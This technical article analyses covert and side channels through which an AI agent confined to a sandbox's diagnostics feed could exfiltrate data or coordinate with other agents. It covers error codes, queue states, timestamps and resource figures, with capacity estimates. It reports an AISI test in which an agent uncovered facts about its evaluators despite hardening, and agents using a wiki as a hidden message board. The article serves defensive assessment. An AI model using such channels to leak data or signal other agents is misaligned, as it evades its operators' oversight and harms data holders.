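# Covert channels left open when an AI agent can only read its sandbox's diagnostics

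## What a diagnostics-only sandbox is and why information can still pass

A sandbox is an environment that restricts a program's access to the machine, network and data around it. Operators use sandboxes to contain AI agents (language models that carry out tasks by running commands and calling other programs) and to keep sensitive data out of their reach. In a diagnostics-only sandbox, the agent cannot open the files inside or see the output of programs that run there. It can read only the diagnostics feed, which consists of the logs, status values, events, error messages and resource figures that the sandbox returns.

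Every item in the diagnostics feed depends on something that happened inside the sandbox, so it can carry information about what happened there. Since the 1970s, computer security has used the term "covert channel" for a path that was not meant for communication but that a sender deliberately uses to pass information against policy. Most work on covert channels predates AI agents, but it still applies because it concerns programs that share a machine, and the code an agent runs is one such program.

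### Two arrangements

In one arrangement, the agent can observe a sandbox but cannot enter it. A commercial product close to this is the DevOps Agent from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which investigates faults in customers' systems. AWS states that the agent's tools cannot change resources, except by opening tickets and support cases. According to AWS, the agent reads the logs and events of clusters run by Kubernetes, software that manages large numbers of isolated containers. It also reads source code and tickets, so it sees more than diagnostics, but it still observes from outside. Anyone who can write to the logs an agent reads can pass information to it. AWS warns that authorised users may be able to modify the logs to plant instructions for its agent.

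In the other arrangement, the agent submits code, the sandbox runs it on data the agent may not see, and only diagnostics come back. Human researchers have worked in nearly this way for years. OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on English health records, has them write their code against randomly generated dummy data, then runs the finished code on real patient records without giving them direct access. The Bennett Institute (2025) explains that researchers then see log files and summary results inside a secure viewing tool, and that at least two trained people check any output before it leaves. The researcher has already read the log by the time this check takes place.

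Agents commonly get more than this. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* documents a container without internet access in which the model Claude runs commands. Claude receives the program's standard output, its error messages and a return code, or else one of six fixed error codes, such as the one for exceeding the time limit. Removing the standard output would leave a poor diagnostics-only sandbox, because the program writes its own error messages and can put anything in them. The same weakness affects a design in Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, where data stay in the execution environment and the agent sees only what the code logs or returns. In its example, the agent fetches a spreadsheet of 10,000 rows and sees only the five that its own code selected.

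One competition host restricts diagnostics more tightly, treating error traces as a form of output. In the forum thread *Submission error*, navarunj asked why an entry had failed without explanation. The host replied that entrants get the full error trace when their model fails on training data, but none when it fails on the hidden data, "to prevent data leakage".

### What a real agent sandbox logs

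OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox software for AI agents, gives a fair idea of how much a feed can contain. NVIDIA's *Sandbox Logging* describes a log that covers network connections, processes, file-access policy and configuration changes. Each security event takes up one line, in a shorthand that NVIDIA designed for "quick human and agent scanning". When a program tries to reach a site that no rule allows, the line records

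- the time, to the millisecond
- the class of event, out of ten, and its severity, out of six levels
- the program's path and process number
- the destination and port
- the decision, and a reason such as "no matching policy".

The agent inside the sandbox also gets a version of this. When OpenShell's proxy refuses a connection, it returns a short error code, an explanation that NVIDIA calls suitable for an agent's transcript, and sometimes the specific cause, such as which program the policy does not allow. For some refusals, it adds the missing rule and next steps. This detail is useful because an agent that knows why it failed wastes less time, but it also gives the agent more distinct responses to learn from.

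When a filter inspects messages on an open web connection, NVIDIA keeps the messages themselves and any free text from the filtering service out of the log. The log still records the sequence number, a reason code and each message's length in bytes before and after filtering.

Resource figures can be just as fine-grained. *Sandbox metrics*, from E2B, a company that hosts sandboxes for agents, shows timestamped readings collected every five seconds, with processor use to two decimal places and memory and disk use in bytes. In the sample data, memory use rises from 32,681,984 to 33,316,864 bytes between consecutive readings, while processor use falls from 20.33 to 0.2 per cent.

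Who reads these diagnostics depends on the set-up. OpenShell's supervisor, which keeps the log, runs separately from the workload, and NVIDIA's *Accessing Logs* describes how operators stream the log from outside the sandbox through a central gateway. The log file is therefore not readily available to an agent in the sandbox, but an agent that an operator has asked to watch the sandbox may have the whole log.

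### Three flows of information

Discussions of leakage through diagnostics tend to run together three flows, which differ in who sends and who receives.

Data inside the sandbox can reach the agent. For example, if a submitted job fails on a malformed patient record, the error message may include the record. A diagnostics-only limit is meant to stop this flow of data.

Information can also pass between agents that share a machine or a service, even when their sandboxes are fully isolated at the file and network level. OpenShell, for example, refuses a request that uses one sandbox's credential to get another sandbox's configuration, and logs the reason as "cross_sandbox". This closes the direct path, but sandboxes on the same physical machine (known as co-residence) still share its processor, memory and disk, so an agent in one can detect the load from the other.

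Finally, an agent can pass information to someone who sees its resource footprint, such as an operator with a dashboard, a billing department, or a stranger who has found an open metrics page. NVIDIA's *Observability Overview* notes that the gateway's metrics endpoint has no authentication and tells operators to restrict who can reach it. The endpoint is off by default, and its figures describe the gateway, not individual sandboxes. OpenSAFELY publicly lists on its website which jobs are running, what they do, who requested them and when. It does this for openness, which is a good reason, but the list also lets anyone with a browser observe the footprint.

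To exfiltrate data is to move it out of a place where policy requires it to stay. The term covers flows from the sandbox to the agent and from the agent to an observer of its footprint. To coordinate is to act on a shared understanding, and the term refers to flows between agents. Coordinating can take much less information than exfiltrating, since two agents may need only one bit to decide whether to go ahead, while copying out a database takes many.

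### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) described this problem long before AI agents existed. It imagined a customer who runs someone else's program, called a service, on confidential data. The service might do its job perfectly and also leak the data to its owner, and the customer would generally never find out. The confinement problem is how to constrain the service so that it cannot transmit information to anyone except its caller. The second arrangement above closely matches this one, with the agent as the owner of the submitted program and the data holder as the customer.

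Lampson listed ways a service might leak information, and two of them matter most here. One is the bill. The service's owner needs a copy to get paid, and the service can encode information in the amount. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of bills reduces the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but eliminating it takes more far-reaching measures. Like the bill, a diagnostics feed can't simply be abolished, because its recipient has a legitimate claim to it.

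Providers also still issue actual bills. Where Anthropic charges separately for code execution, the rate is $0.05 per container-hour beyond a free monthly allowance, with a five-minute minimum. Whatever the purpose of that minimum, it makes all runs shorter than five minutes look the same on the bill, which is a restriction of form in Lampson's sense.

Lampson's other example is system load. A service can vary how much it computes relative to how much it reads and writes, and a program running at the same time can detect the effect on the machine's performance. This channel is noisy and may be very slow, but Lampson noted that codes from information theory can get a message through reliably as long as the effect is not zero. His receiver had to infer the load from its own slowdown, whereas a receiver with a feed that prints processor use to two decimals can read the load directly.

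Lampson sorted these leaks into three kinds of channel:

1. Storage, which the service can write and an unconfined program can read, at once or later.
2. Legitimate channels, such as the bill.
3. Covert channels, "not intended for information transfer at all", such as the effect on system load.

In the 1973 note, he uses "covert" more narrowly than later authors, who also count the misuse of storage as covert.

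### Why restricting permissions does not solve it

Lampson first considered an extreme way to prevent leaks by removing permissions. Under a rule he called total isolation, a confined program may not call any other program. This would prevent leaks as long as the program also kept no memory from one run to the next. But the rule is impractical because hardly any program can run without calling on the operating system. A program does so whenever it reads from a disk, needs a page of memory that is not loaded, or reaches the end of its turn on the processor, often without an explicit request.

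So the operating system has to be trusted, and a trustworthy one has to find and block every channel. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could identify them all in even a moderately complex system.

A permission determines whether a program may perform an action on an object, but covert channels consist of the side effects of allowed actions. A job must be able to use memory, take time and fail. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), written for the US government's National Computer Security Center, gives an example involving error messages. UNIX refuses to delete a directory that still has files in it, so a user who isn't allowed to look inside can find out whether it is empty by trying to delete it. Multics, an earlier system, allowed such deletions and so did not have this channel. Removing the channel from UNIX would mean changing behaviour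 that ordinary programs may rely on.

Gligor argues that covert channels will appear as long as programs share processors, memory, data buses or disks, however the operating system is specified. Giving each processor its own cache reduces contention but does not eliminate these channels.

*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system that restricts an agent's permissions about as far as possible, but it also concludes that covert channels "cannot be completely eliminated". The agent has no general calls for files, networks or processes. It declares its task in advance, and if the declaration does not mention the network, its environment contains no network functions. Information can still pass through the timing of calls, the size of outputs, whether the agent makes a call at all, and its choice among several equally legitimate wordings. The architecture is conceptual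 and the paper reports no measurements, so this conclusion is the designers' judgement and does not estimate how much information could leak.

Lampson proposed that the customer determine everything the service puts into its legitimate and covert channels. The customer would compute the bill from a published price list, and the operating system would slow the program down or add spurious disk activity until its load matched the customer's specification. He admitted that this might take a lot of resources. A less demanding option, for a customer who can accept some leakage, is to bound the capacity, which is the highest rate in bits per second at which information can pass with as few errors as wanted.

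### Covert, side, storage and timing channels

A covert channel requires a sender who leaks information deliberately, for example by submitting a job that fills part of the disk solely so that the job's author will notice the change in the disk figure. A side channel leaks information without a cooperating sender. For example, the memory use of a job that was not written to leak anything still rises with the size of the table it loads, so anyone who reads the memory figure learns roughly how big the table is.

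Covert channels divide into storage channels and timing channels. In a storage channel, the receiver reads a value that the sender has changed, such as a job's return code. In a timing channel, the receiver learns from when something happens or how long it takes, such as the delay before a job's completion event arrives. Gligor keeps this distinction for consistency with the official criteria of the time, but concedes that there is no fundamental difference in theory. A timestamp in a diagnostic log, for example, blurs the distinction because it is a stored value that records when something happened. An agent can read it hours later without a clock of its own.

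Whether a flow counts as covert also depends on the policy. The same message can violate a rule that separates two programs completely and be allowed under a rule that lets one write to the other. Gligor adds that the notion applies only where users cannot waive the policy at their own discretion. A program that can legitimately hand the data over in an ordinary file does not need a covert channel. Raw error text creates the same problem in a diagnostics-only sandbox. A feed that passes on whatever the submitted program writes is an open channel, and there is little point in measuring the covert ones until someone has dealt with it.

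### What a sender and a receiver need

Gligor reduces a covert channel to a variable inside the trusted part of the system, an operation that alters it, and an operation that lets someone view it. The sender must be able to alter the variable, and the receiver must be able to view it. The shared resource matrix is a method for finding such variables. In a diagnostics-only sandbox, the diagnostics feed gives the agent the viewing operation by design, so an assessor has to find out who can alter what the feed displays.

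The sender and receiver also have to stay synchronized, so that the receiver does not miss a value or read the same one twice. They can do this through further variables or a common clock, which a feed with timestamps supplies. They must also agree beforehand on what the readings mean. An agent that submits code can set the meanings itself because it writes the sender, but an agent that only watches needs a cooperating sender inside the sandbox, such as another agent, a tampered software component or a person who can write to the logs.

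Other programs on the same machine disturb the readings. Error-correcting codes can compensate for this but lower the transmission rate, so a busy machine slows a channel without necessarily closing it.

A side channel needs only a receiver and some figure in the feed that varies with the data. It requires no prior agreement, so an agent watching a sandbox can learn from every such figure it reads, even with no accomplice inside.

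## Listing the channels in logs, status values and events

An assessor has to find a covert channel before measuring or narrowing it. The best-known search method is the shared resource matrix, which the computer scientist Richard Kemmerer published in 1983. The assessor draws up a table of everything that programs on a system share against everything they can do, and looks for items that one program can change and another can see. In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, a history of the field, Millen recalls that people preferred this method to the automated tools then available, which needed formal specifications that "no real programmer liked to write". The matrix could be filled in from a brief summary of a system's commands, though Millen adds that nobody recommended this.

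### How the matrix works

Each row of Kemmerer's matrix is an attribute of a shared resource, such as a file's contents, its size, or the lock that shows whether a program is using it. Each column is an operation that programs can request from the trusted part of the system, such as creating or opening a file. In each cell, the assessor writes R if the operation reads the attribute and M if it modifies it. Gligor puts the operations in rows and the attributes in columns, but the result is the same.

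Listing attributes instead of files captures variables that a list of permissions omits. Gligor notes that covert channels use variables that people don't normally regard as data, such as the number of free entries in an internal table. These variables often have no security label of their own, so the system's access rules do not cover them.

Kemmerer's minimum conditions for a channel are that the sender and receiver both have access to the same attribute of a shared resource, and that something starts them both and keeps their actions in the right order. For a storage channel, the sender must also be able to make the attribute change, and the receiver must be able to detect the change. For a timing channel, both need a time reference such as a clock, and the sender must be able to affect how long the receiver takes to detect a change. If any condition fails, there is no channel of that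 kind. However, ruling out a timing channel because the agent has no clock is risky, since a diagnostics feed may contain several. Gligor advises assessors to consider every independent source of timing in a system. In a feed, these could include log timestamps, metric timestamps and the arrival time of each event.

The first pass through the matrix finds only direct reading. The next step, called a transitive closure, adds indirect reading. Suppose an agent cannot see how many jobs are waiting in a queue, but a status program reads the queue's length and sets each job's status accordingly. When the agent reads its job's status, it also learns something about the queue. The assessor therefore marks the agent's operation as reading the queue length too, and repeats this step until it adds no new marks.

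This step requires knowing what happens inside the trusted software. Gligor says that an assessor who has only the manual can skip the closure, because it adds nothing about internal flows. Customers of a hosted sandbox usually have only the manual, so they have to find the indirect flows by testing or by asking the vendor.

Finally, the assessor looks for attributes that one party can modify and another can read against the policy, and gives each possible channel one of four labels:

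- L, if the two parties already have a legal channel between them
- N, if nobody could gain useful information from it
- S, if the sender and the receiver are the same
- P, if it is a potential covert channel.

In a diagnostics-only sandbox, S is the label most likely to be misapplied. An agent and the job it submits may run under one account, so a conventional analysis could treat them as one party and dismiss every flow between them. But the job can read data that the agent is not allowed to see, and the diagnostics-only limit exists to keep the two apart, so they need separate entries in the matrix.

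### A matrix for an imagined feed

In this example, a service runs jobs for two agents on the same machine. Each job uses data that its agent is not allowed to see. The first agent's feed has six items: the error code, job status, log line and timestamp for its own job, and the event count and CPU figure for the whole machine. The second agent gets the same two machine-wide figures and four items about its own job, which would need separate rows. An operator can see everything.

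The table's columns list the parties rather than their operations, to keep the table small. "Indirectly" marks a change made through another shared resource, and a dash means that the assessor has found no route.

| Item in the first agent's feed | First agent's job | Second agent's job | First agent | Second agent | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error code | changes | changes indirectly | sees | – | sees |
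| Job status | changes | changes indirectly | sees | – | sees |
| Event count | changes | changes | sees | sees | sees |
| Log line | changes | – | sees | – | sees |
| Timestamp | changes | changes indirectly | sees | – | sees |
| CPU figure | changes | changes | sees | sees | sees |

The first agent's job can change all six items and the first agent can see them all, so each item could carry the protected data out. Each agent could also signal the other through the event count and the CPU figure.

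A real matrix would be longer, mainly because "log line" covers too much for one row. Gligor's rule is to treat variables as one only if nobody can view or alter them independently. The OpenShell line described earlier has a program path, a destination, a port, a severity and a reason. A program can vary several of these separately, so each of those needs its own row.

Cells can also depend on circumstances. Gligor's example is the UNIX operation that creates a file. If the file does not exist, the operation reduces the number of free file records. If the file exists, the operation empties it, which increases free disk space but leaves the number of free file records unchanged. An assessor who tried the operation once would find only one of these effects. Submitting a job only once, with valid input on an idle machine, would likewise miss effects that occur under other conditions.

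### Status values and event counts

Gligor sorts the storage channels found in Secure Xenix, a hardened version of UNIX, into two basic types. A resource-exhaustion channel depends on whether a shared resource has run out. One program can use up the resource, and another detects this when the system refuses its request. An event-count channel depends on how much of a resource is in use, or on some other change in its status, and doesn't require the resource to run out. The observing program either asks the system for the status or infers it from the result of a request.

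A diagnostics feed makes a full disk and event counts easier to observe, as it does with system load. An agent can read that the disk is full without requesting any space. Event counts are even easier to observe because the feed routinely reports them.

Exhaustion channels can survive careful access control. Millen first learned of covert channels at a meeting about an experimental secure kernel, the core of an operating system, at MITRE, an American research organisation. Millen had just proved mathematically that the kernel obeyed the Bell-LaPadula model, a formal set of rules about which programs may read and write which data. The kernel's designer, Lee Schiller, then explained that a program handling secret data could signal to a less trusted one by using up the disk quota. Millen found this "profoundly disturbing". The proof covered who could read and write the kernel's protected objects,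 so it could be correct without ruling out a signal through the quota.

An example closer to a modern job service comes from Trusted Solaris, a version of Sun's Solaris operating system for organisations that handle data at several levels of secrecy. Oracle's *Eliminate Covert Channels*, a page in the system's guide for developers, describes a server that keeps a queue of requests from its clients. Clients can add and remove requests without special privileges. Because the queue has a finite size, one client can affect whether it is full and another can find out, so the full or not-full state can serve as a covert channel even if neither client can see the other's requests.

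Many services that run jobs for agents have a queue of this sort, and its state can reach the feed in several forms, such as a job status of "waiting", a "try again later" error, or a gap between submission and start times. An assessor who lists only the feed's own fields will record these as three unrelated items. Giving the queue its own row shows that all three depend on it and that hiding one leaves the other two visible.

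The Trusted Solaris page tells developers to find and eliminate such channels in privileged applications, which are programs the system exempts from some of its rules. The software that collects a sandbox's diagnostics is often similarly privileged, because it has to observe every workload to report on any of them.

### Error messages

Millen (1987) points out in *Covert Channel Capacity*, a paper mainly about measuring channels, that refusing access also gives away information. Millen argues that covert channels exist because a computer has sources of information besides the stored objects to which it controls access, and gives the example of "the very error messages that deny access to some objects".

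The system has to check something before it refuses a request, and its answer depends on the result. If it gives one answer for a file that does not exist and another for a file the requester is not allowed to open, the requester learns which files exist, even though every request failed and nobody broke an access rule.

The UNIX refusal to delete a directory that still contains files, described earlier, is a channel of this type. Gligor classes it as noiseless because the sender and receiver can use a private directory, where no other user can affect whether the error appears. The processor-scheduling channels he describes are noisy, like Lampson's load channel. When an assessor with little time ranks channels, the error code deserves attention as early as the CPU figure, which looks like the richest item in a feed. The error code may have only a handful of values, but the receiver can often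 read them without error.

For each error code, the assessor needs to know what condition produces it and who can influence that condition. For example, whether a timeout code appears can depend on the data the program is processing and on how busy neighbouring programs keep the machine, even though the vendor fixed the code's wording in advance and the program cannot alter it. The same question applies to codes for running out of memory or disk space. It usually does not apply to syntax error codes, because they depend only on text that the agent wrote itself.

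When a sandbox returns detailed reasons for its refusals, as OpenShell does, the assessor lists each possible reason separately, because each may depend on a different part of the system's state.

### Manuals, source code and the entries they miss

The quality of a matrix depends on the information used to fill it in. Gligor reports a test in which analysts used the Xenix reference manuals to fill in a matrix for three internal variables of the UNIX file system. An automated tool then analysed the source code of Secure Xenix for the same variables. The matrix based on the manuals lacked about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another. Even for the operations that the analysts had found, more than half of the marks came from the tool.

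These figures cover three variables in one system, decades ago, so they don't provide an error rate for today's documentation. But there is little reason to expect sandbox documentation to do better, because vendors write it to help people use the product, not to list everything that can affect a status field. The Xenix test gives reason to doubt entries like the dash in the log-line row of the imagined matrix.

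Source code is a much better basis. According to Gligor, it could reveal all the storage channels except those caused by hardware. It also shows where in the code someone could later add delays or record attempts to use a channel. But analysing it is laborious. Applying one method by hand to Secure Xenix took two programmer-years of highly skilled work.

An assessor who cannot read everything could start with the code that produces the diagnostics. Gligor describes a comparison of the formal specification of SCOMP, a secure system from Honeywell, with its code. A significant amount of the code had no counterpart in the specification, including the code for performance monitoring, auditing and debugging. People had considered this code irrelevant to the security policy, but it could contain variables that serve as storage channels. In a diagnostics-only sandbox, code of this kind produces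 nearly everything the agent sees.

Automated analysis also flags flows that are not covert channels. One tool left 68 possible violations in SCOMP that the analysts could not rule out by proof, and only 14 of them caused covert channels. Another tool flagged 117 illegal flows in a program of about twenty lines, and all but one were false. These tools tracked how values moved between variables but did not account for the checks that would stop a forbidden flow when the program ran.

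A flow can also be real but useless to a sender. In Secure Xenix, starting a new process alters the table of open files by raising the count of processes using each file. But it does not take up an entry in the table, so it cannot contribute to the channel that depends on free entries. Gligor calls a channel potential until somebody finds a realistic scenario in which it works. For a diagnostics feed, it is safer to keep potential channels on the list and note what each one lacks, since a new field or a change of settings may supply it.

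Gligor's guide explains American evaluation criteria that required developers of more secure systems to conduct "a thorough search for storage channels", and at higher levels for timing channels as well. The criteria did not prescribe a method, but Gligor considers an ad hoc, undocumented search unacceptable because evaluators could not repeat it on test cases they chose. A matrix meets this standard if the assessor records the source of each mark (the manual, the code or a test) and the software version.

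### What an agent found from inside a sandbox

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, has shown how much a careful team can overlook. Its *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. The team ran OpenClaw in a sandbox on AISI's research platform and told it to find out as much as it could about how and why it had been deployed. At first they blocked all external network access, except through internal relays that let the agent reach language models.

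The agent identified the institute from domain names in the network configuration and in security certificates. It inferred an employee's full name from a username in the container's network settings. It recognised the cloud provider and the specific hardware from hardware identifiers and version strings, and it worked out how the platform routed and authenticated requests to the models from its own configuration files. A single request returned the names of more than a thousand models that the institute had fine-tuned (trained further for particular purposes). The agent used these names to reconstruct an accurate timeline of the institute's research themes.

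After each round, the team tried to harden the sandbox, for example by adding a layer that showed the agent only dummy keys and addresses. AISI reports that the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover the same information.

This result is more useful as evidence about lists made by hand than about diagnostics feeds. The people hardening the sandbox knew the platform and had just seen what the agent could find, yet closing the routes they knew about was not enough, because the same fact was available in several places. It would have been more useful to take the fact, such as the institute's name, and search for every place it appeared. The result does not measure what a diagnostics feed leaks, because the agent could run tools and open configuration files, which is far more access than a feed gives, and it was told to look for this kind of information. The institute's summary also covers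 only one agent on one platform and gives no success rate.

The experiment also shows a gap in the matrix method. Kemmerer's conditions require a sender who can change something, but a domain name or username may stay the same for years. No program modifies it during a run, so its row has no M and the assessor would pass over it, even though a reader can still learn something from it through a side channel with no sender. The assessor therefore has to check who can change each field in the feed and what a reader could learn from it if it never changes. Paths, host names, model names and version numbers in log lines are the obvious places to look, because people choose them for convenience and rarely think of them as disclosures.

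Removing everything does not fully solve the problem. AISI warns that an agent can infer from an empty environment that it is being tested. A missing field can also be informative, particularly if it is missing only in some circumstances, so the matrix should also record when each item does not appear.

### Reads that leave something behind

In the imagined matrix, the two agents only see items and never change them. This holds only if reading the feed has no lasting effect that anyone else can detect. If a read adds a line to an access log, updates a "last viewed" time, clears a counter of new events or uses up part of a shared request allowance, an agent can use its reads to pass on what it has seen, and the path that the assessor took to be one-way runs in both directions.

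An operation's name is poor evidence of what it does. Gligor describes a Secure Xenix operation called "msgget", which sounds like it only requests a message queue but both views and alters the same internal variable. The system's security checks prevented any illegal flow, but analysts had to examine the code to establish this.

The web has a similar convention that GET requests, which browsers and programs use to fetch pages, should do nothing except retrieve. Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Safe Methods*, which reproduces part of an early web standard, says that such requests should count as "safe". But the standard also says that nobody can ensure that a server produces no side effects when it answers one, and that some services treat those effects as a feature. It addresses who is responsible for the effects, and says that users are not accountable for ones they did not ask for.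 An assessor still has to deal with the effects, whoever is to blame for them.

*Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a swarm of AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used DseWiki, a public German-language wiki for software developers, as a message board for six weeks in 2026. Cornelißen's lesson for defenders is that GET is not a security boundary.

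There is an exact way to state what a harmless read would be. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined the idea of noninterference in 1982, and Gligor sets it out as follows. Let X and Y be two users of a system, and let *w* be any sequence of inputs that ends with one from Y. Write Y(*w*) for the output that Y receives at the end, and *w*/X for the same sequence with all of X's inputs deleted. Then X does not interfere with Y if

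Y(*w*) = Y(*w*/X) for every possible *w*.

In other words, Y's view is always the same as if X had never done anything. To check reads alone, the assessor can delete only the agent's reads from the inputs and ask whether another agent or a person with a dashboard would ever see a difference.

Nobody can try every possible sequence, but a theorem by the same two authors reduces the work. It is enough to show that each single input from X leaves the system in a state that Y cannot tell apart from the previous one, either immediately or through any later observation. Later observation matters for a feed because an access log may not show a read until somebody next opens it, and a usage report may not show it until the end of the month. Gligor warns that doing this analysis by hand may be impractical for a large system, and that it best suits components with few shared variables. A diagnostics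 feed may have only a few read operations, so checking those is more manageable than checking the whole sandbox.

If the source code is not available, the assessor can compare what every other party sees with and without the read, including any logs, counters and bills that arrive later. If there is a difference, the reading agent needs a "changes" mark in that row of the matrix. The absence of a difference is weaker evidence, because the effect may appear only when a counter is nearly full or a log is about to be replaced. The test is worth repeating in those conditions.

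## Estimating how much a channel can carry

A matrix shows that a channel exists, but not whether it could leak a password in a second or in a year. To rank the channels on the list, an assessor needs a rate for each one, in bits per second. The method comes from Claude Shannon's 1948 paper *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, in which he worked out how much information a telegraph or telephone line can carry. He treats each message only as a choice from a set of possible messages, whatever it means. This suits covert channels, where an error code can stand for anything the sender and receiver have agreed on.

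### Counting the possible readings

Suppose a feed can show only "running" or "stopped". A reader who has no idea which to expect learns one bit from it. Two such readings have four possible combinations and carry two bits, and three readings have eight and carry three bits. In general, a reading with N distinguishable values carries at most log₂ N bits, where log₂ N is the power to which 2 must be raised to get N.

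Shannon's simplest example is a teletype, a machine that sends typed text along a wire using 32 symbols of equal duration. Each symbol carries five bits because 2⁵ is 32, so a machine that sends *n* symbols per second has a capacity of 5*n* bits per second. Shannon notes that this is the maximum and that the actual rate depends on what people send. A status field that nearly always shows "running" also carries much less than its maximum in normal use, but a sender who wants to leak data can use every value.

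A channel's capacity depends on how many values can actually appear, which may be fewer than the format allows. Both memory readings in E2B's sample data are multiples of 4,096 bytes, a common size for the blocks, called pages, in which an operating system allocates memory. If every reading is such a multiple, a machine with 2³⁰ bytes of memory has only about 2¹⁸ possible readings, and each one carries 18 bits instead of 30. Two readings are too few to establish this pattern, so an assessor should use the larger count until the vendor or the source code confirms that all readings are multiples of 4,096.

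### Mutual information and capacity

A reading carries the full log₂ N bits only if all its values are equally likely and it always reflects what the sender did. To deal with other cases, Shannon used entropy, which measures how uncertain someone is about a value X before seeing it:

H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

Here P(x) is the probability of the value x, and the sum runs over all possible values. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) describes −log₂ P(x) as the "surprise" of seeing x, which makes entropy the average surprise. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. A coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because heads is the expected result and usually occurs.

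Now let X be what the sender does and Y what the receiver reads. After reading Y, the receiver may still be partly uncertain about X. This remaining uncertainty is the conditional entropy, H(X|Y). The mutual information is the amount by which the reading has reduced the uncertainty:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Shannon gives the example of a line that carries 1,000 binary symbols per second and gets one in a hundred wrong. The line delivers 919 bits per second, not 990, because the receiver does not know which ten symbols are wrong, and that uncertainty reduces the rate by 81 bits per second. Subtracting only the errors is more clearly wrong when the line is so noisy that its output has nothing to do with its input. Half the symbols would still be right by chance, but the line would carry no information, since the receiver could do just as well by tossing a coin.

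A sender can also choose how often to use each symbol. Capacity is the mutual information for the best possible choice:

C = max I(X;Y)

With suitable codes, a sender can get arbitrarily close to this rate with arbitrarily few errors, but cannot exceed it. Older guides, including Gligor's, often call the same quantity "maximum bandwidth". Moskowitz and Kang object to that term because bandwidth already has another meaning in communications engineering.

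Mutual information is symmetric, so I(X;Y) also equals H(Y) − H(Y|X). It therefore cannot exceed H(Y), which is at most log₂ N for a reading with N possible values. This limit holds whatever the sender does and however the sandbox works inside, so an assessor can calculate a ceiling on capacity from the format of the feed and the timing of the readings, without seeing any source code.

Applying these definitions to a computer requires deciding what counts as one use of the channel. Millen proposed in 1987 that each use, or trial, end when the receiver gets an output. The input is then everything the sender has done since the previous output, and other users' activity acts as noise. In a diagnostics-only sandbox, a trial would end each time the agent reads the feed, and the input would be whatever the job had done since the previous read.

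To convert bits per trial into bits per second, the assessor has to know how often the agent reads the feed. If it reads very rarely, each reading may carry a lot of information, but the rate per second tends towards zero. If it reads so often that the job has usually done nothing new, each reading carries much less than the capacity. Millen found the effect of such frequent reading on the rate per second unclear.

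Millen also connected capacity with noninterference, the test for harmless reads described earlier. If the sender does not interfere with the receiver, and the sender's actions are independent of everyone else's, the mutual information between sender and receiver is zero. Zero mutual information does not guarantee noninterference, because a sender can affect what the receiver sees without conveying any information.

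### A shortcut based on operation times

Millen called the calculation of capacity "tedious even for a small example". Gligor gives a simpler formula for the rate of a channel:

B = b / (Tr + Ts + 2Tcs)

Here *b* is the number of bits per transfer, usually taken as one. Ts is the average time the sender needs to set the variable, and Tr is the average time the receiver needs to read it and prepare for the next transfer. Tcs is the time the processor takes to switch between programs, which counts twice because control must pass to the receiver and back.

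Gligor applies the formula to a channel in Secure Xenix that depends on whether a table of file records is full. On an IBM PS/2, setting took 3.05 milliseconds on average, reading and preparation took 12.1, and the two switches took 6. That makes 21.15 milliseconds per bit, or 47.28 bits per second.

The formula assumes that the channel has no noise, that no other programs are running, and that the sender and receiver stay synchronized without overhead. These assumptions all raise the estimate, which is appropriate for a worst case. Other programs can reduce a channel's rate by up to about 75 per cent, but Gligor tells assessors to ignore this reduction because the machine may not always be busy. The formula also assumes that zeros and ones take equally long to set and occur equally often, which is less safe because it can make the estimate too low.

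The times need to come from the fastest operations that would work for the channel. In Secure Xenix, a single operation could both enlarge and shrink files. *Estimating and Measuring Covert Channel Bandwidth in Multilevel Secure Operating Systems* (Shieh, 1999) lists 0.4 milliseconds for enlarging and 420 milliseconds for shrinking. Only shrinking frees disk space, so using the faster time would greatly exaggerate the rate of a channel that depends on the number of free blocks. Gligor also wants assessors to record the machine's configuration, since adding memory alone can change the times.

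The polling interval of a diagnostics feed will often be much longer than any of these operations. If an agent can read a status only every ten seconds, a few milliseconds of processor switching hardly matter, and the formula reduces to bits per reading divided by the polling interval.

### Symbols that take different times

A telegraph dot is shorter than a dash, so Shannon needed a definition of capacity for symbols of unequal length. If N(t) is the number of different messages that take exactly time *t* to send, the capacity of a noiseless channel is the limit of log₂ N(t) / t as *t* grows.

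Millen applied this to covert channels in 1989. *The Channel Capacity of a Certain Noisy Timing Channel* (Moskowitz and Miller, 1992) describes his example. A system answers a query after one clock tick, or after two if the sender interferes. The answer is always the same, so only the delay carries information.

A message that lasts *t* ticks must end with either a one-tick or a two-tick symbol. If it ends with the short one, the rest of the message lasts *t* − 1 ticks, and if it ends with the long one, the rest lasts *t* − 2. Therefore

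N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2)

One message lasts one tick and two messages last two ticks, so the numbers continue 3, 5, 8, 13, the Fibonacci sequence. For long messages, N(t) grows in proportion to xᵗ. Putting xᵗ into the equation and dividing by it gives

1 = x⁻¹ + x⁻²

The positive solution is (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.618, so the capacity is log₂ 1.618, or about 0.69 bits per tick. A sender who uses both symbols equally often sends one bit every 1.5 ticks on average, or 0.67 bits per tick. The sender can reach capacity by using the short symbol about 62 per cent of the time.

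Here the simpler formula would be only 4 per cent too low, but the error grows as the durations differ more. Gligor's second example is a channel that depends on whether a directory is empty. On the PS/2, deleting an empty directory took 180 milliseconds, while a failed attempt to delete one containing files took 3,020. The simpler formula gives 0.572 bits per second. Gligor's guide gives 0.512 for Millen's method, but this must be a mistake, since a maximum cannot be lower than a rate the channel can achieve. The guide's own solution to the equation, x = 1.00051598 with time in milliseconds, gives 0.744 bits per second, which is 30 per cent higher than the simpler estimate.

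Job durations can differ by much more than this. A job may fail immediately on bad input or run for minutes until it reaches its time limit. If an error code can report either outcome, an assessor should use Millen's method, or else divide the bits per reading by the shortest possible duration to get a higher but safe estimate.

### Whether noise closes a channel

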